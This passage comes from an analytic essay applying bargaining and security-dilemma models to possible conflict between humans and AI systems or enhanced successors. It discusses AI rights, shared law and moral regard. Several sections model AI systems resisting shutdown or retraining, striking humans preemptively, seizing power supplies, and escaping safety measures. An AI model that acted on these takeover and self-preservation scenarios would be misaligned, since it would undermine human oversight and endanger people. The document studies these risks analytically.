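**The cost of staying armed.** Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. A state may prefer to fight once rather than pay forever for the forces it needs to deter an attack. In the basic example, suppose each side had to spend more than a tenth of the pot on weapons every year, and the winner of a war could disarm. An even split would then be worth less than the 0.4 that each side expects from war.

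*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more hopeful reply. It argues that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and that humans and AGI would too. Some of its examples come from nature, but the relative strength of two animal species rarely changes within a few years, so these examples are poor evidence about the shifts that worry Goldstein.

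### Limits on fighting

Goldstein's third concern is that humans and AI would struggle to keep a war limited. He models this as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limited war is therefore the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too.

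Human enemies often limit their fighting by using focal points, which are conspicuous stopping places that each side expects the other to notice. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the examples of a shoreline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An army may spare enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein points out that AI systems might have no cities or civilians, and that their data centres might be inside human cities. In that case, humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for their own civilians' safety.

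This is a good reason to expect that a war between humans and AI would be terrible, but a weaker reason to expect one to begin. If both sides thought war would destroy half of the pot instead of a fifth, the bargaining range would widen from 0.2 to 0.5. Fearon also thinks it farfetched that two states would fail to solve a pure coordination problem, since they could talk. Talking would help less if the two sides had no equivalent losses to trade.

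However, making war more destructive can also make it more likely. Baliga and Sjöström describe a game in which each side can try to occupy disputed territory and make its own retreat too humiliating. If both sides try this and each attempt succeeds half of the time, both succeed in a quarter of cases, and war follows. If war would be more destructive, an opponent concedes more to a successful occupier, which makes the tactic more tempting. In one version of the game, this raises the risk of war.

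### Stakes that cannot be divided

Bargaining may also fail if the stakes can't be divided, since there may then be no settlement within the range. Fearon accepts this in theory but doubts that it explains many wars, because states can pay each other or combine several disputes in one settlement. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody proposed letting the candidates take turns. Taking turns was possible in principle, but it would have broken too many conventions for people at home to accept it.

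The sides could also toss a coin for an indivisible prize. A fair toss is worth 0.5 to each of two equally strong sides, more than the 0.4 each expects from war. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 0.4 from fighting. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, because a deal that both sides prefer to war exists but the loser cannot be trusted to keep it.

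Values affect whether people will accept any of these arrangements. Baliga and Sjöström cite Ron Hassner's argument that disputes over sacred places allow no compromise, because each side will accept only complete victory. People who feel this way may be as offended by a coin toss as by a partition. Such disputes need not involve a difference in values, since two peoples may fight over a site because both revere it. Successors who didn't care about human holy places would be easier to bargain with over them than a rival human sect would be.

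Some disputes between humans and successors can be divided even if they seem indivisible at first. For example, the law could give each copy of an emulated person a fraction of a vote. Compromise would be harder with people who believed copies were not persons at all, or with copies who considered a fractional vote an insult.

### When AI systems would fight one another

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine conflict between AI systems. Their reasoning is also relevant to conflict with humans, because they ask whether more capable minds would overcome the obstacles that Fearon identified.

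There are reasons to think the two sides can bargain instead of fighting. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that an AI system could make copies of itself for a rival to inspect, or that two systems could build a third whose goal was to carry out their treaty. These methods could let each side learn what the other is hiding and trust it to keep its promises. But AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can prove their intentions, and a system that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind its rivals. It may also be impossible to verify how willing a whole civilisation of complex minds is to fight.

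Such methods would only partly help humans. Humans might learn to read an AI system's intentions, but they cannot offer their own brains for inspection, and their governments change. So an AI system that feared a preventive attack would have the same trouble trusting humans as human enemies have trusting each other.

The ability to make firm commitments also creates a new danger. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post last edited in July 2026, assumes that two AI systems have no secrets and can make fully believable promises. They can still end up fighting if one commits to getting half of a resource and the other commits to getting 70 percent before either knows of the other's commitment. The post describes commitments that depend on what the other side commits to, including a rule to renegotiate if the first demands clash. Clifton adds that more credible commitments could make conflict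 worse by encouraging AI systems to threaten one another.

Clifton also considers AI systems whose preferences make bargaining harder. A spiteful system gains from its opponent's losses, which corresponds to a high k. An unforgiving one would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. A system that enjoys risk may fight despite poor odds. He considers the extreme cases unlikely, but even mild versions shrink the bargaining range, which leaves less margin for misjudgement and broken promises. Training might produce spite by accident if it rewarded systems for outscoring their rivals, because a system can improve its relative score by harming them.

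Giving AI systems the right goals would not be enough to prevent conflict. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that an AI system that tries to do what its overseers want might still get them into a conflict they would not endorse. The system might lack the skills to cooperate with other systems, or misunderstand what its overseers would want in a negotiation.

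### Which failures come from different values

One can sort these failures by imagining successors who are just as strong, opaque and fast-growing, but who want what humans ordinarily want.

| What blocks the bargain | Main source | With ordinary human wants |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged strength | Difference in kind | Remains |
| Fear of a later, harsher bargain | Growth in power | Remains unless successors care about original humans |
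| No shared limits on fighting | Difference in kind | Remains |
| Stakes that neither side will divide | Values, whether shared or different | Could ease or worsen |
| Dislike of how the other side lives | Difference in values | Mostly disappears |

Goldstein's three causes of war therefore do not depend on how far AI values are from human ones. He assumes the two sides have conflicting goals, which gives them something to bargain over, and then explains why the bargain might fail. Human history supports what he says about shifts in power. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and those powers had fairly similar aims.

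Original humans would have less reason to start a preventive war if their successors cared enough about them not to use their new strength to impose a harsher bargain. But humans would need to know this in advance, because kind successors might look just as dangerous as indifferent ones if nobody could read their minds.

### Making AI more like humans

Goldstein proposes designing AI systems to resemble humans. If they analysed evidence as humans do, the two sides would be more likely to agree about who would win a war. If some AI systems were clearly civilians, each side could agree to spare the other's civilians. He also suggests giving AI systems physical bodies, and perhaps a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Where no natural equivalents exist, the two sides could publish a list that matches each human city with a computing centre, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard.

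These measures make AI resemble humans in kind, but not necessarily in what it wants. Some could still create new rivalries, because a population with land has borders to defend and may want more land. In Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, similar tastes make war over land more likely. Copying the way humans reason would be safer than copying their needs.

His other proposals do not require resemblance. Better tests of AI capabilities would reduce misjudgement. Trade would give both sides more to lose from war, and to encourage trade he suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, as he and Salib argue elsewhere. He also suggests building AI systems with many different architectures, so that they would struggle to act together against humans. That might prevent an organised attack, but it would also mean that no one could make and enforce a bargain on behalf of all AI systems.

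Limiting how fast AI capabilities grow is the proposal that best fits Fearon's mathematics, because slower growth lets the two sides compensate each other as power shifts. This would help regardless of what the AI systems wanted. Successors might accept such a limit while they were weak, since Fearon notes that a rising power may have reason to limit its own growth to avoid being attacked. They would have less reason to accept it once they were strong enough to survive an attack.

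## Whether shared law can replace shared values

In Fearon's model, a bargain has to hold without anyone to enforce it. Within a country, people make deals every day with strangers whose religion or politics they may detest, and most of these deals hold because courts and police can enforce them. Hanson thinks the same arrangement could keep the peace with successors. He thinks people should worry less about what robots will want and more about the law that humans and robots will share.

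### Choosing a country

In 2009, Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most people would look for a place where they had friends, where employers wanted their skills, where goods were cheap, and where their lives and belongings would be safe. Hardly anyone would choose by comparing how nations answer survey questions about values. A retiree would care less about whether employers wanted their skills, but would otherwise look for the same things. Hanson thinks humans will be like the working migrant until robots are vastly more capable than humans, and like the retiree after that.

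In his 2010 post on Overcoming Bias, a response to a paper on artificial minds by the philosopher David Chalmers, he lists three reasons to fear foreigners and says Chalmers gives no further reason to fear robots. The first is an inherited fear of strangers, which made sense when people could keep the peace only with those they knew. The second is that richer foreigners may outbid us, a risk that grows when they share our tastes, such as a liking for sea views. The third is war and theft. He says differing values matter mainly to the first reason, which he thinks has little relevance today. War and theft remain real dangers, but humans have reduced them by getting better at making commitments and monitoring one another, neither of which requires much sympathy. He argues that the chance of foreigners robbing us someday is hardly a reason to exterminate them now.

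He advises having the two populations live among each other, so that many alliances based on shared interests include members of both. He also advises using the same institutions to settle disputes within each population and between them. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he quotes his own 1994 essay on uploads, which asks why short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people. Its answer is that short people know blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall.

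Hanson added a note to the 2010 post saying that he does not claim values make no difference, and that he objects to an obsession with how much they differ overall. In 2009 he had already named some exceptions. Newcomers who can vote might overturn the law that protects you, and very unhappy ones might revolt.

The first exception is larger than he allows, because law is itself a shared good. Two populations can live under one law without agreeing about much else, but they have to agree about the law, and whoever can outvote the rest decides what counts as property, as theft and as a person. The example of the retiree obscures this problem, because a retiree moves to a country whose laws already suit him and can leave if they change.

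### Why each side would attack

Hanson assumes a working legal order. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask how humans and AI systems could arrive at one when each has reason to strike first. Their article in the *Virginia Law Review* makes the same central claims as the draft they circulated in 2024.

The game is between humans and AI systems of moderate power, which humans cannot reliably control but which would still take a risk by attacking. Each side can either ignore the other or attack it, meaning try to disempower it permanently. For humans, switching an AI system off or retraining it counts as an attack. The payoffs are illustrative.

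| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by doing nothing. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking back and 0 by doing nothing. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

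Humans want to switch off a system because it spends resources on goals they don't share. The system foresees this and wants to stop them. Threats of punishment would not deter it, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

War is nearly certain in Salib and Goldstein's model largely because they assume that weapons make a surprise attack more rewarding than peace. If such an attack destroyed so much that the attacker got only 2,900, each side would leave alone an opponent it trusted not to attack. They acknowledge that another game might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Fearon doubted that striking first often brings a large enough advantage to rule out a deal.

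### Why a right not to be harmed is too little

One remedy is for the law to protect AI systems as it protects animals from cruelty. Such a law might forbid humans to delete an AI system or change its goals, but still let them make it work for them all day.

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit AI** | 1,000 each | humans 3,500, AI 1,500 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

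An exploited AI system now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. Humans get more from exploiting it than from leaving it alone, so they continue. This peace would end if humans stopped exploiting the system, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by staying quiet.

The arrangement is also fragile, because the right moves value from humans to AI without creating any. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation. No version of the right can therefore work unless a one-sided human attack was worth more than 4,000 to begin with.

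AI systems would also have little reason to believe the promise. Protecting them requires humans to give something up every day, and humans who expected AI to become more powerful than them would be tempted to break the promise while they still could.

### How contracts change the game

A sale benefits both parties, but without law it is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 3 for goods she values at 6. She gains 3 if she pays, but 6 if she takes the goods without paying. The seller also does better if he takes the money and keeps the goods. A court that makes the defaulting party pay removes the temptation to cheat.

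| What happens | Without enforceable contracts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only the seller keeps it | buyer 5, seller 0 | 2 each |
| Only the buyer keeps it | buyer 0, seller 5 | 2 each |
| Neither keeps it | 1 each | 1 each |

Courts could not enforce a contract not to go to war, since the winner would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on many small contracts. For example, an AI system might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, because otherwise humans could back their offers with threats. Corporations, which are also non-human and pursue goals of their own, already have all of these rights.

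Each round of trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans trade** | humans 0, AI 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Peace is now stable if both sides expect it, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If all future trade is worth 5,100 to each side, a side will keep the peace only if it puts the chance of being attacked below about 9 percent. At 6,000 the limit is 50 percent, and at 10,000 it is 83 percent.

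To build this trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, as soon as AI systems can benefit from them. Humans could dominate weak systems, so choosing to trade with them instead would be a credible sign of good faith.

### How much trade it takes

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that both sides value distant trades as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general just require more rounds. That is wrong if each round counts for a fixed fraction δ of the one before, because even an endless series of trades is then worth only

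3 / (1 − δ).

When δ is 0.99, this comes to 300, and more rounds will not raise it. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent a round. Partners who trade every day could therefore discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still remain at peace, but if they traded once a year, almost any impatience would lead to war.

Hostile values also make trade worth less. Suppose again that each side loses k for every unit the other gains, because it dislikes what the other will do with it. A trade that brings each side 3 is then worth only 3(1 − k) to each. If k is 0.5, the total passes 5,000 after 3,334 rounds, and if k is 1, no amount of trade is enough. Contracts can therefore take the place of shared values when the parties are indifferent to each other, but not when each finds the other's prosperity intolerable.

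A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an online post making the strategic case for AI rights, asks what would stop humans from passing a law to confiscate AI wealth once there was plenty of it. Another replies that after enough rounds, trade would have made humans too rich for confiscation to be worthwhile. The model supports this reply because it fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever the attack comes, as if the attacker had to hand back its earlier gains. But humans who turned on AI systems after twenty years of trade would keep the vaccines, so only future trade can deter them. If both sides could foresee a date after which trade would be worthless, each would want to attack just before it, and each, expecting this of the other, would want to attack even sooner.

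### Rights that could arm an enemy

An AI system with property could use it to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold some rights that humans have. AI systems would have no right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. They would also have duties, such as not buying weapons or political influence, and the penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped them become ungovernable. These penalties could deter AI systems because they would have property to lose.

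This may be a poor offer for the AI system. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, better cognition and more resources are useful for almost any goal, and the offer restricts cognitive improvement in exchange for limited access to resources. For emulations, a ban on unsupervised copying would mean they could not have children as they pleased.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make matters worse in one case. A moderately powerful system might trade peacefully, grow rich and strong enough not to need humans, and then attack when humans had no hope of winning. They reply that war is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. But this depends on the assumption that attacking is the best move by default. If the risk of war without rights were only 20 percent, humans could lose a great deal by making their rivals rich.

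*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post that builds on Salib and Goldstein's paper, proposes going further. When AI agents show signs of wanting things humans don't, the usual plan is to stop them from escaping or subverting safety measures. The post suggests instead granting them the autonomy they ask for, with the long-term aim of bringing them into the legal system as owners of themselves who can sign contracts. It admits that this appears risky and would probably be very unpopular. One advantage is that a system that can ask openly for what it wants has less reason to hide it. But any system would have reason to accept such a deal, including one that planned to attack later.

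On AXRP, Salib also discussed whether a company could profit from building an AI system with rights. If the system keeps what it earns, the company needs another way to recover what it spent. He also discussed how to tell one AI system from another, which matters for contract law. If a system took out a loan and then copied itself a thousand times, the lender would have to know which copies owed the money.

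### When humans have nothing left to sell

This trade requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think they might have it for a long time, thanks to comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do them because that half hour is worth $500. An AI system devoted to finding prime numbers might likewise pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself.

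This works if the system is short of something that humans don't use, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, every human it employs uses up its scarcest resource, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Even if humans can always find some work, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover their food.

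At that point humans become Hanson's retirees, living on property they already own. Chalmers doubted that this would be safe, and the two debated it in print. Hanson's *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012) argues that the conflicts Chalmers describes are common between generations. Hanson proposed strictly enforcing retirement savings and bequests, so that older generations could provide for themselves and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He expected descendants to honour such contracts for fear that breaking them would undermine all other contracts.

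Chalmers replied that the gap in power between old and young humans is far smaller than the gap between humans and advanced AI systems. He thought humans might have too little to offer such systems, which might have little incentive to respect human law. He pointed out that invading societies have often ignored the existing arrangements of the people they invaded. Hanson's plan was supposed to make the successors' values less important, but Chalmers thought its success would depend largely on those values.

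Another weakness in Hanson's comparison is that workers who robbed pensioners would set a precedent for their own old age, but no AI system expects to become an elderly human. His argument works only if successors have some other reason to think they could be robbed next.

### Whether robbing humans would set a precedent

The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, even without affection, a balance of force or trade. On his account, even if humans lived entirely off what they owned, AI systems that took it would weaken property in general and so threaten themselves. As evidence that respect for property is a convention, he describes hunter-gatherers who enforced sharing through ridicule, ostracism and occasionally the murder of a skilled hunter who kept too much. If humans could learn the convention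 after enforcing sharing in this way, other minds might learn it too.

The fear of setting a precedent protects humans best once they are relatively poor. Suppose they own 1 percent of all wealth, and seizing it carries a 5 percent chance of a wider breakdown that would cost successors half of what they have. The seizure would make successors about 1 percent richer, at an average loss of 2.5 percent, so they would not attempt it. If humans owned a third of all wealth, seizing it would make successors 50 percent richer, and the same risk would be well worth taking. Humans would therefore need some other protection during the transition, when they still own most of the world.

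Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that violating humans' property rights would set a precedent that AIs need to fear. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book, points out that AI systems could enforce property rights among themselves and leave humans out. Humans never considered property rights for the dodo, and they also excluded people of other cultures.

Whether shared law would protect humans depends largely on where their successors could draw the line between those it protects and those it doesn't. Short people can't safely agree to rob tall people, because nobody knows where tallness begins. The line between software and biological people is much clearer, and a rule that allowed robbing only biological people would threaten no AI system. But a rule that allowed robbing the useless would threaten every system that expects a better model to replace it. Enhanced people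 would have the most trouble drawing a clear line, at least while they still married and had children with everyone else.

Mixing the populations, as Hanson advises, could help protect human claims. If humans and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and used the same courts, successors could not easily cancel human claims without disturbing their own. Special statutes for humans living on reservations would be easier to repeal, because successors could do so and leave the rest of their law intact.

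Shared law still needs someone to enforce it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, describes the rule of law as a huge group that stands ready to crush anyone who tries to dominate the weak. The rule of law works only while most of that group, weighted by power, remains committed to it. Majorities could rob minorities today and mostly don't, but nobody is sure why. If the reason applies to any agents who live together, humans are probably safe. If the reason is human empathy or conformism, humans are safe only with successors who have inherited those traits, and law would not have replaced shared values.

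### Losing ground lawfully

If successors keep the law, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their retirement income in a vast, rich and strange world, though not at its center. Unlike the horses that cars replaced, humans would own property. If that property rose in value along with the successors' economy, a small holding might be enough to live on.

Whether shared law would protect people depends on what they own. At 3 percent interest, $10,000 grows to about $192,000 in a century, or 19 times as much. If successors wanted the same farmland and its rent rose by 5 percent a year, feeding a person from rented land would cost 131 times as much after that century. Families who owned their fields, or shares in whatever was driving up the rent, could still afford to eat. Families who had only money in the bank would slowly go hungry, and those who had lived on wages would go hungry first,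 even though nobody had broken a contract or stolen anything.

Governments might not protect humans. They now have a reason to listen to their citizens because they depend on them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If successors did all three, humans would keep their influence only as long as successors allowed it. A parliament could then take most human property through land taxes or planning rules, a little each year, without ever committing an obvious crime for humans to resist.

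This displacement would be peaceful at first but might not stay so, since even a very weak side may fight for what it needs to survive. If the law protected property while people who owned none starved, they would have little reason to obey it. Someone would have to feed them to prevent a revolt, and the successors would have to decide whether they cared enough to pay for the food or would rather put the revolt down.

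## Whether fear or moral regard changes the outcome

People sometimes kill neighbours who have taken nothing from them. Annas and colleagues expect such killings between ordinary humans and a new human species, however much land or energy each side has. They made this forecast to support a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which would outlaw starting a pregnancy with an embryo that was cloned or deliberately given heritable changes. They reason that people who learned to clone would soon try to make better children instead of copies. If this worked, they argue, it would create a new species or subspecies, which could lead to slavery, slaughter or a pre-emptive strike by ordinary humans.

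They also argue that a new species would be more dangerous than a new nation or religion because human rights rest on membership of one species. All people feel pain and hunger in the same way, so people everywhere are reluctant to accept that the strong may kill or torture the weak. Posthumans would no longer share this common humanity.

The forecast requires two distinct groups, contempt on one side, fear on the other, and the means to attack. The means depend on power, not on what either side wants. The other three conditions might require a difference in values, or a visible difference in kind might be enough.

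### Two distinct groups

Enhancement is unlikely to split people cleanly into two groups. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied to Annas and colleagues that it would more probably produce a continuum of people modified to different degrees, overlapping with the range of unmodified people. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, examined how much genetic change would make a new species. Any two living humans differ at about 3 million DNA letters, or one in a thousand. Modern humans and Neanderthals differ at about three in a thousand, yet they had fertile children together. Even if a difference of two in a thousand were enough to make a new species, Kornienko thinks it very unlikely that enhancement would change the 6 million letters required.

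Barriers to breeding usually matter more than the number of genetic changes in forming a new species, and they can arise quickly. On the Galápagos islands, finches from one island bred with local finches on another. Their offspring had larger beaks, did not attract local mates, and within two generations bred only with one another. Enhanced people might likewise find everyone else unattractive, but Kornienko expects some marriages between enhanced and unenhanced people unless a totalitarian state prevented them. Parents could also make their children infertile with unenhanced partners, but the children would gain nothing from it. Enhanced people would also not be much alike, since some parents would choose musical talent and others strength or kindness. Rueda's scenario of a slow separation into two species is therefore possible in principle, but ordinary parental choices would probably not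 cause it.

Unequal access could still divide a society. Annas and colleagues dismiss the idea of equal access to enhancement because, by their figures, fewer than ten percent of people had access to modern medicine in 2002. Kornienko replies that most technologies eventually become cheaper and spread. Both could be right if enhancement stays expensive for a generation before it spreads, and that might be long enough to create two classes who distrust each other.

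People can also treat a group as separate without a biological boundary. Kornienko concedes that racists have treated other humans as a separate subspecies without any genetic basis, and that the public might see enhanced people the same way. Everyone could therefore regard the two groups as distinct even while both wanted the same houses and careers. Her reassurance is also limited to genetics. Emulations and AI systems would be separate from biological humans from the start, without any control of marriage, so the premise fits them better than it fits the genetically altered people Annas and colleagues had in mind.

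### Contempt

Bostrom points out that some human group may always decide that another is fit for slavery, and that modern societies use law to prevent this without requiring their citizens to be equally able. Like Hanson, he uses the example of height. The tallest 90 percent of the population could kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent, but they don't. Kornienko adds that mathematicians reason far better than average and that professional basketball players are far taller and stronger, yet neither group has produced a supremacist movement. She says supremacists today are more often poor, badly educated and low in status.

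These comparisons are only mildly reassuring. Mathematicians excel at one thing, depend on other people for nearly everything else, and often have children who are bad at mathematics. Slave owners were seldom poor, which suggests that supremacism doesn't require poverty. If poverty and low status do feed supremacist movements, unenhanced people who had lost their work and standing would be more likely than the enhanced to start one. That would make contempt from the enhanced less plausible, but it would make the pre-emptive strike by the unenhanced that Annas and colleagues fear more plausible.

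In *Humanism for personhood*, the transhumanist Hughes (2004) rejects the claim that rights depend on species, which he calls "human-racism". He thinks rights and citizenship should belong to persons, meaning beings capable of thought, feeling and conscience, whether they are apes, humans, posthumans or machines. People who defended slavery or denied women the vote claimed that Africans and women were biologically unfit for equality, and their opponents won by appealing to shared capacities.

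Hughes writes about who ought to have rights, whereas Annas and colleagues also predict who will respect them. The history he cites counts against part of that prediction, because belonging to the same species as their owners did not protect slaves. But a standard based on capacities may not protect ordinary humans either. Hughes excludes fetuses and the brain-dead because they lack the relevant capacities. Successors could adopt his principle but require a more demanding capacity, such as some form of reflection that no unenhanced human can manage.

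Bostrom is more hopeful. He notes that Western societies have given full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who are not white, and he sees no rule that some people must lose status when others gain it. But the people excluded in those cases had the same capacities as everyone else, and those who excluded them were wrong about the facts. Successors who thought humans less capable would be right, so they would need some other reason to respect humans, such as a belief that anyone who can suffer or make plans deserves consideration.

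Contempt therefore requires a difference in values about whose interests count. Even then, a population could despise its neighbours but leave them alone because it had nothing to gain by attacking. Slavery benefits the enslavers only if the slaves' work is worth more than the effort of guarding them, which is doubtful for humans among much more capable minds.

### How measures for safety cause alarm

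Groups can fear each other even when they share the same values. In a security dilemma, what one side does for its own safety makes others feel less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone may end up in more danger. John Herz coined the term in 1950 to describe states that arm themselves. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, the political scientist McIntosh (2010) applied it to human enhancement. Each government is unsure how its rivals are enhancing their own people, so it has reason to assume the worst and to match or exceed them. Firms and small groups are under similar pressure, and McIntosh thinks attempts at regulation are virtually certain to fail.

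His examples come from DARPA, the American military's research agency. One programme aimed to keep soldiers thinking clearly without sleep for at least 96 hours, and possibly more than 168. Such soldiers would alarm a neighbouring country whether their government meant to invade it or only to guard the border. The dilemma is more severe when outsiders can't tell offensive measures from defensive ones, and many enhancements would be hard to classify. For instance, a population that made itself immune to a disease would be safe from a biological weapon using that disease, but could also release one without harming itself.

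McIntosh's timetable for the technology was too optimistic. He reprints a forecast, based on the judgements of conference participants, that by 2025 human bodies would be easier to repair and more resistant to ageing and biological weapons. No army has such soldiers yet. His dilemma would also set countries against each other at first, with enhanced and unenhanced people on both sides. It would lead to war between original humans and successors only if the two populations lived under separate authorities or each came to see the other as the main threat.

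Two governments with identical aims could get into this race, and it could then make their people's values diverge. McIntosh expects different cultures to choose different improvements, since a fundamentalist society would want different ones from a liberal society. He also cites the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who argued in 1977 that humans have a biological inhibition against killing, and that soldiers feel guilt when armies override it. An army that could mute the inhibition might do so, both to win and to spare its soldiers distress. If the change were heritable, children would be born without the inhibition.

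A country could instead make its people more cooperative and less aggressive. But McIntosh argues that those who refused to do the same would have the advantage: "In a world of sheep, the wolves rule." This is too simple, since armies depend on cooperation, and killers who could not trust one another would be badly organised. However, people could be loyal to their own group but indifferent to outsiders, and a country that feared its rivals would be inclined to make its people that way.

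McIntosh grants that law might protect unequal people inside a liberal society, but he replies to Bostrom that the world as a whole is not such a society. The tallest ninety percent of a society live under the same police as the shortest ten percent, whereas no common authority restrains two enhanced nations.

### Expecting war can cause it

A small risk of attack can grow into a large one through fear alone. Suppose each of two sides has one of a hundred possible governments, and neither knows which one the other has. Ten would attack no matter what. Fifteen more would attack only if they put the risk of being attacked at 10 percent or higher. Another twenty would do so at 25 percent, another twenty-five at 45 percent, and the remaining thirty at 70 percent.

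If both sides know these figures, each starts by expecting a 10 percent risk of attack. That is enough to make the next fifteen governments attack, so the risk rises to 25 percent. At 25 percent the next twenty attack, which raises it to 45 percent, and the same reasoning then takes it to 70 and finally to 100. War is certain, although ninety of the hundred governments would have kept the peace with a neighbour they trusted.

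Suppose instead that only five would attack no matter what, and that the other five belong with the most patient group. The risk starts at 5 percent and stays there, because nobody else would attack over so small a risk. The chance that at least one side attacks is just under 10 percent. A few hateful people, or a rumour that they exist, can therefore matter far more than the average difference between two populations. So a change in beliefs may reduce the risk of conflict more than a change in values. If each side thought that only five of the other's possible governments would attack no matter what, ninety of its own hundred would stay peaceful even if the true number were ten.

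Strange values can add to the fear even if they are harmless. Original humans can guess fairly well what another human government would regard as an insult or a threat, but they might be unable to do so for minds whose goals they barely understood. They could reasonably think an unprovoked attack more likely, and successors might have the same trouble understanding humans. In this case, the value difference causes war through ignorance, which better information might correct, though it would make matters worse if the successors openly regarded humans as worthless.

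Someone who expects an eventual conflict still has little reason to start one now. The war may never come, and attacking to protect one thing risks everything else that peace lets people keep. This may not hold when power is shifting sharply. People who predict inevitable war tend not to compare attacking now with keeping the peace.

The forecast by Annas and colleagues could feed such a spiral. Their treaty would provoke no posthumans if it prevented their creation, but if it failed, as McIntosh would expect, enhanced children would grow up in a world that had made their creation an international crime and compared it to bioterrorism. They would have reason to fear an attack, and ordinary humans would have reason to think they were afraid. The draft treaty's preamble expresses concern that others might treat altered people unequally or deny them human rights. But the treaty would protect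 them by preventing their birth, which would not help those born anyway. Bostrom prefers to encourage tolerance early and thinks alarming portrayals of modified people are the wrong way to prepare for them.

### Giving weight to what the other side wants

Bostrom relies on institutions in most cases, but he thinks that anyone planning to create a being that could take over the planet, alone or with a few others, would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. Institutions can't restrain a being that is stronger than all of them together, so a difference in values matters most in this case.

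Regard for what others want would matter more there than almost any other value. In "Being nicer than Clippy", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes niceness as giving the preferences of others some weight for their own sake. Clippy is an imaginary AI system that cares only about making paperclips. A nice agent counts strangers' wish to live as a reason not to kill them, even when their goals seem pointless to it and it could kill them safely.

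Carlsmith imagines a sect of kindly, law-abiding humans whose main wish is to fill their garages with paperclips. Their goals are about as far from other people's as Clippy's are, yet nobody has reason to fear them. They might then grow rich by honest trade and control most of the future's resources, while everyone else keeps a secure and ample home. Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly everything into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking what they own. A large value difference combined with regard for others might therefore lead to peaceful displacement.

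The model of a shared good shows how much regard it takes. Let w be the weight that each side gives to the other's payoff, so that 0 is indifference and 1 means caring about the other side as much as one's own. In the earlier example, the side without control of the good gets 40 and the side with control gets 100. If they fight, each can expect 45 on average. A side therefore prefers fighting to yielding only if

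45 + 45w > 40 + 100w,

which holds when w is below 1/11. If each side counted the other's interests for a tenth as much as its own, there would be no war. When war is cheap, it takes far more regard. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by only 5 instead of 25, w would have to be above about 0.71.

Moral regard would also restrain a population strong enough to take what it liked without loss. Such a population would take something worth 60 to itself only if the victims' loss, multiplied by w, was less than 60. With w at 0.1, it would not kill people for that gain if they had 1,000 to lose, but it would still take a field worth 100 to them. Slight regard would therefore prevent massacres more reliably than dispossession.

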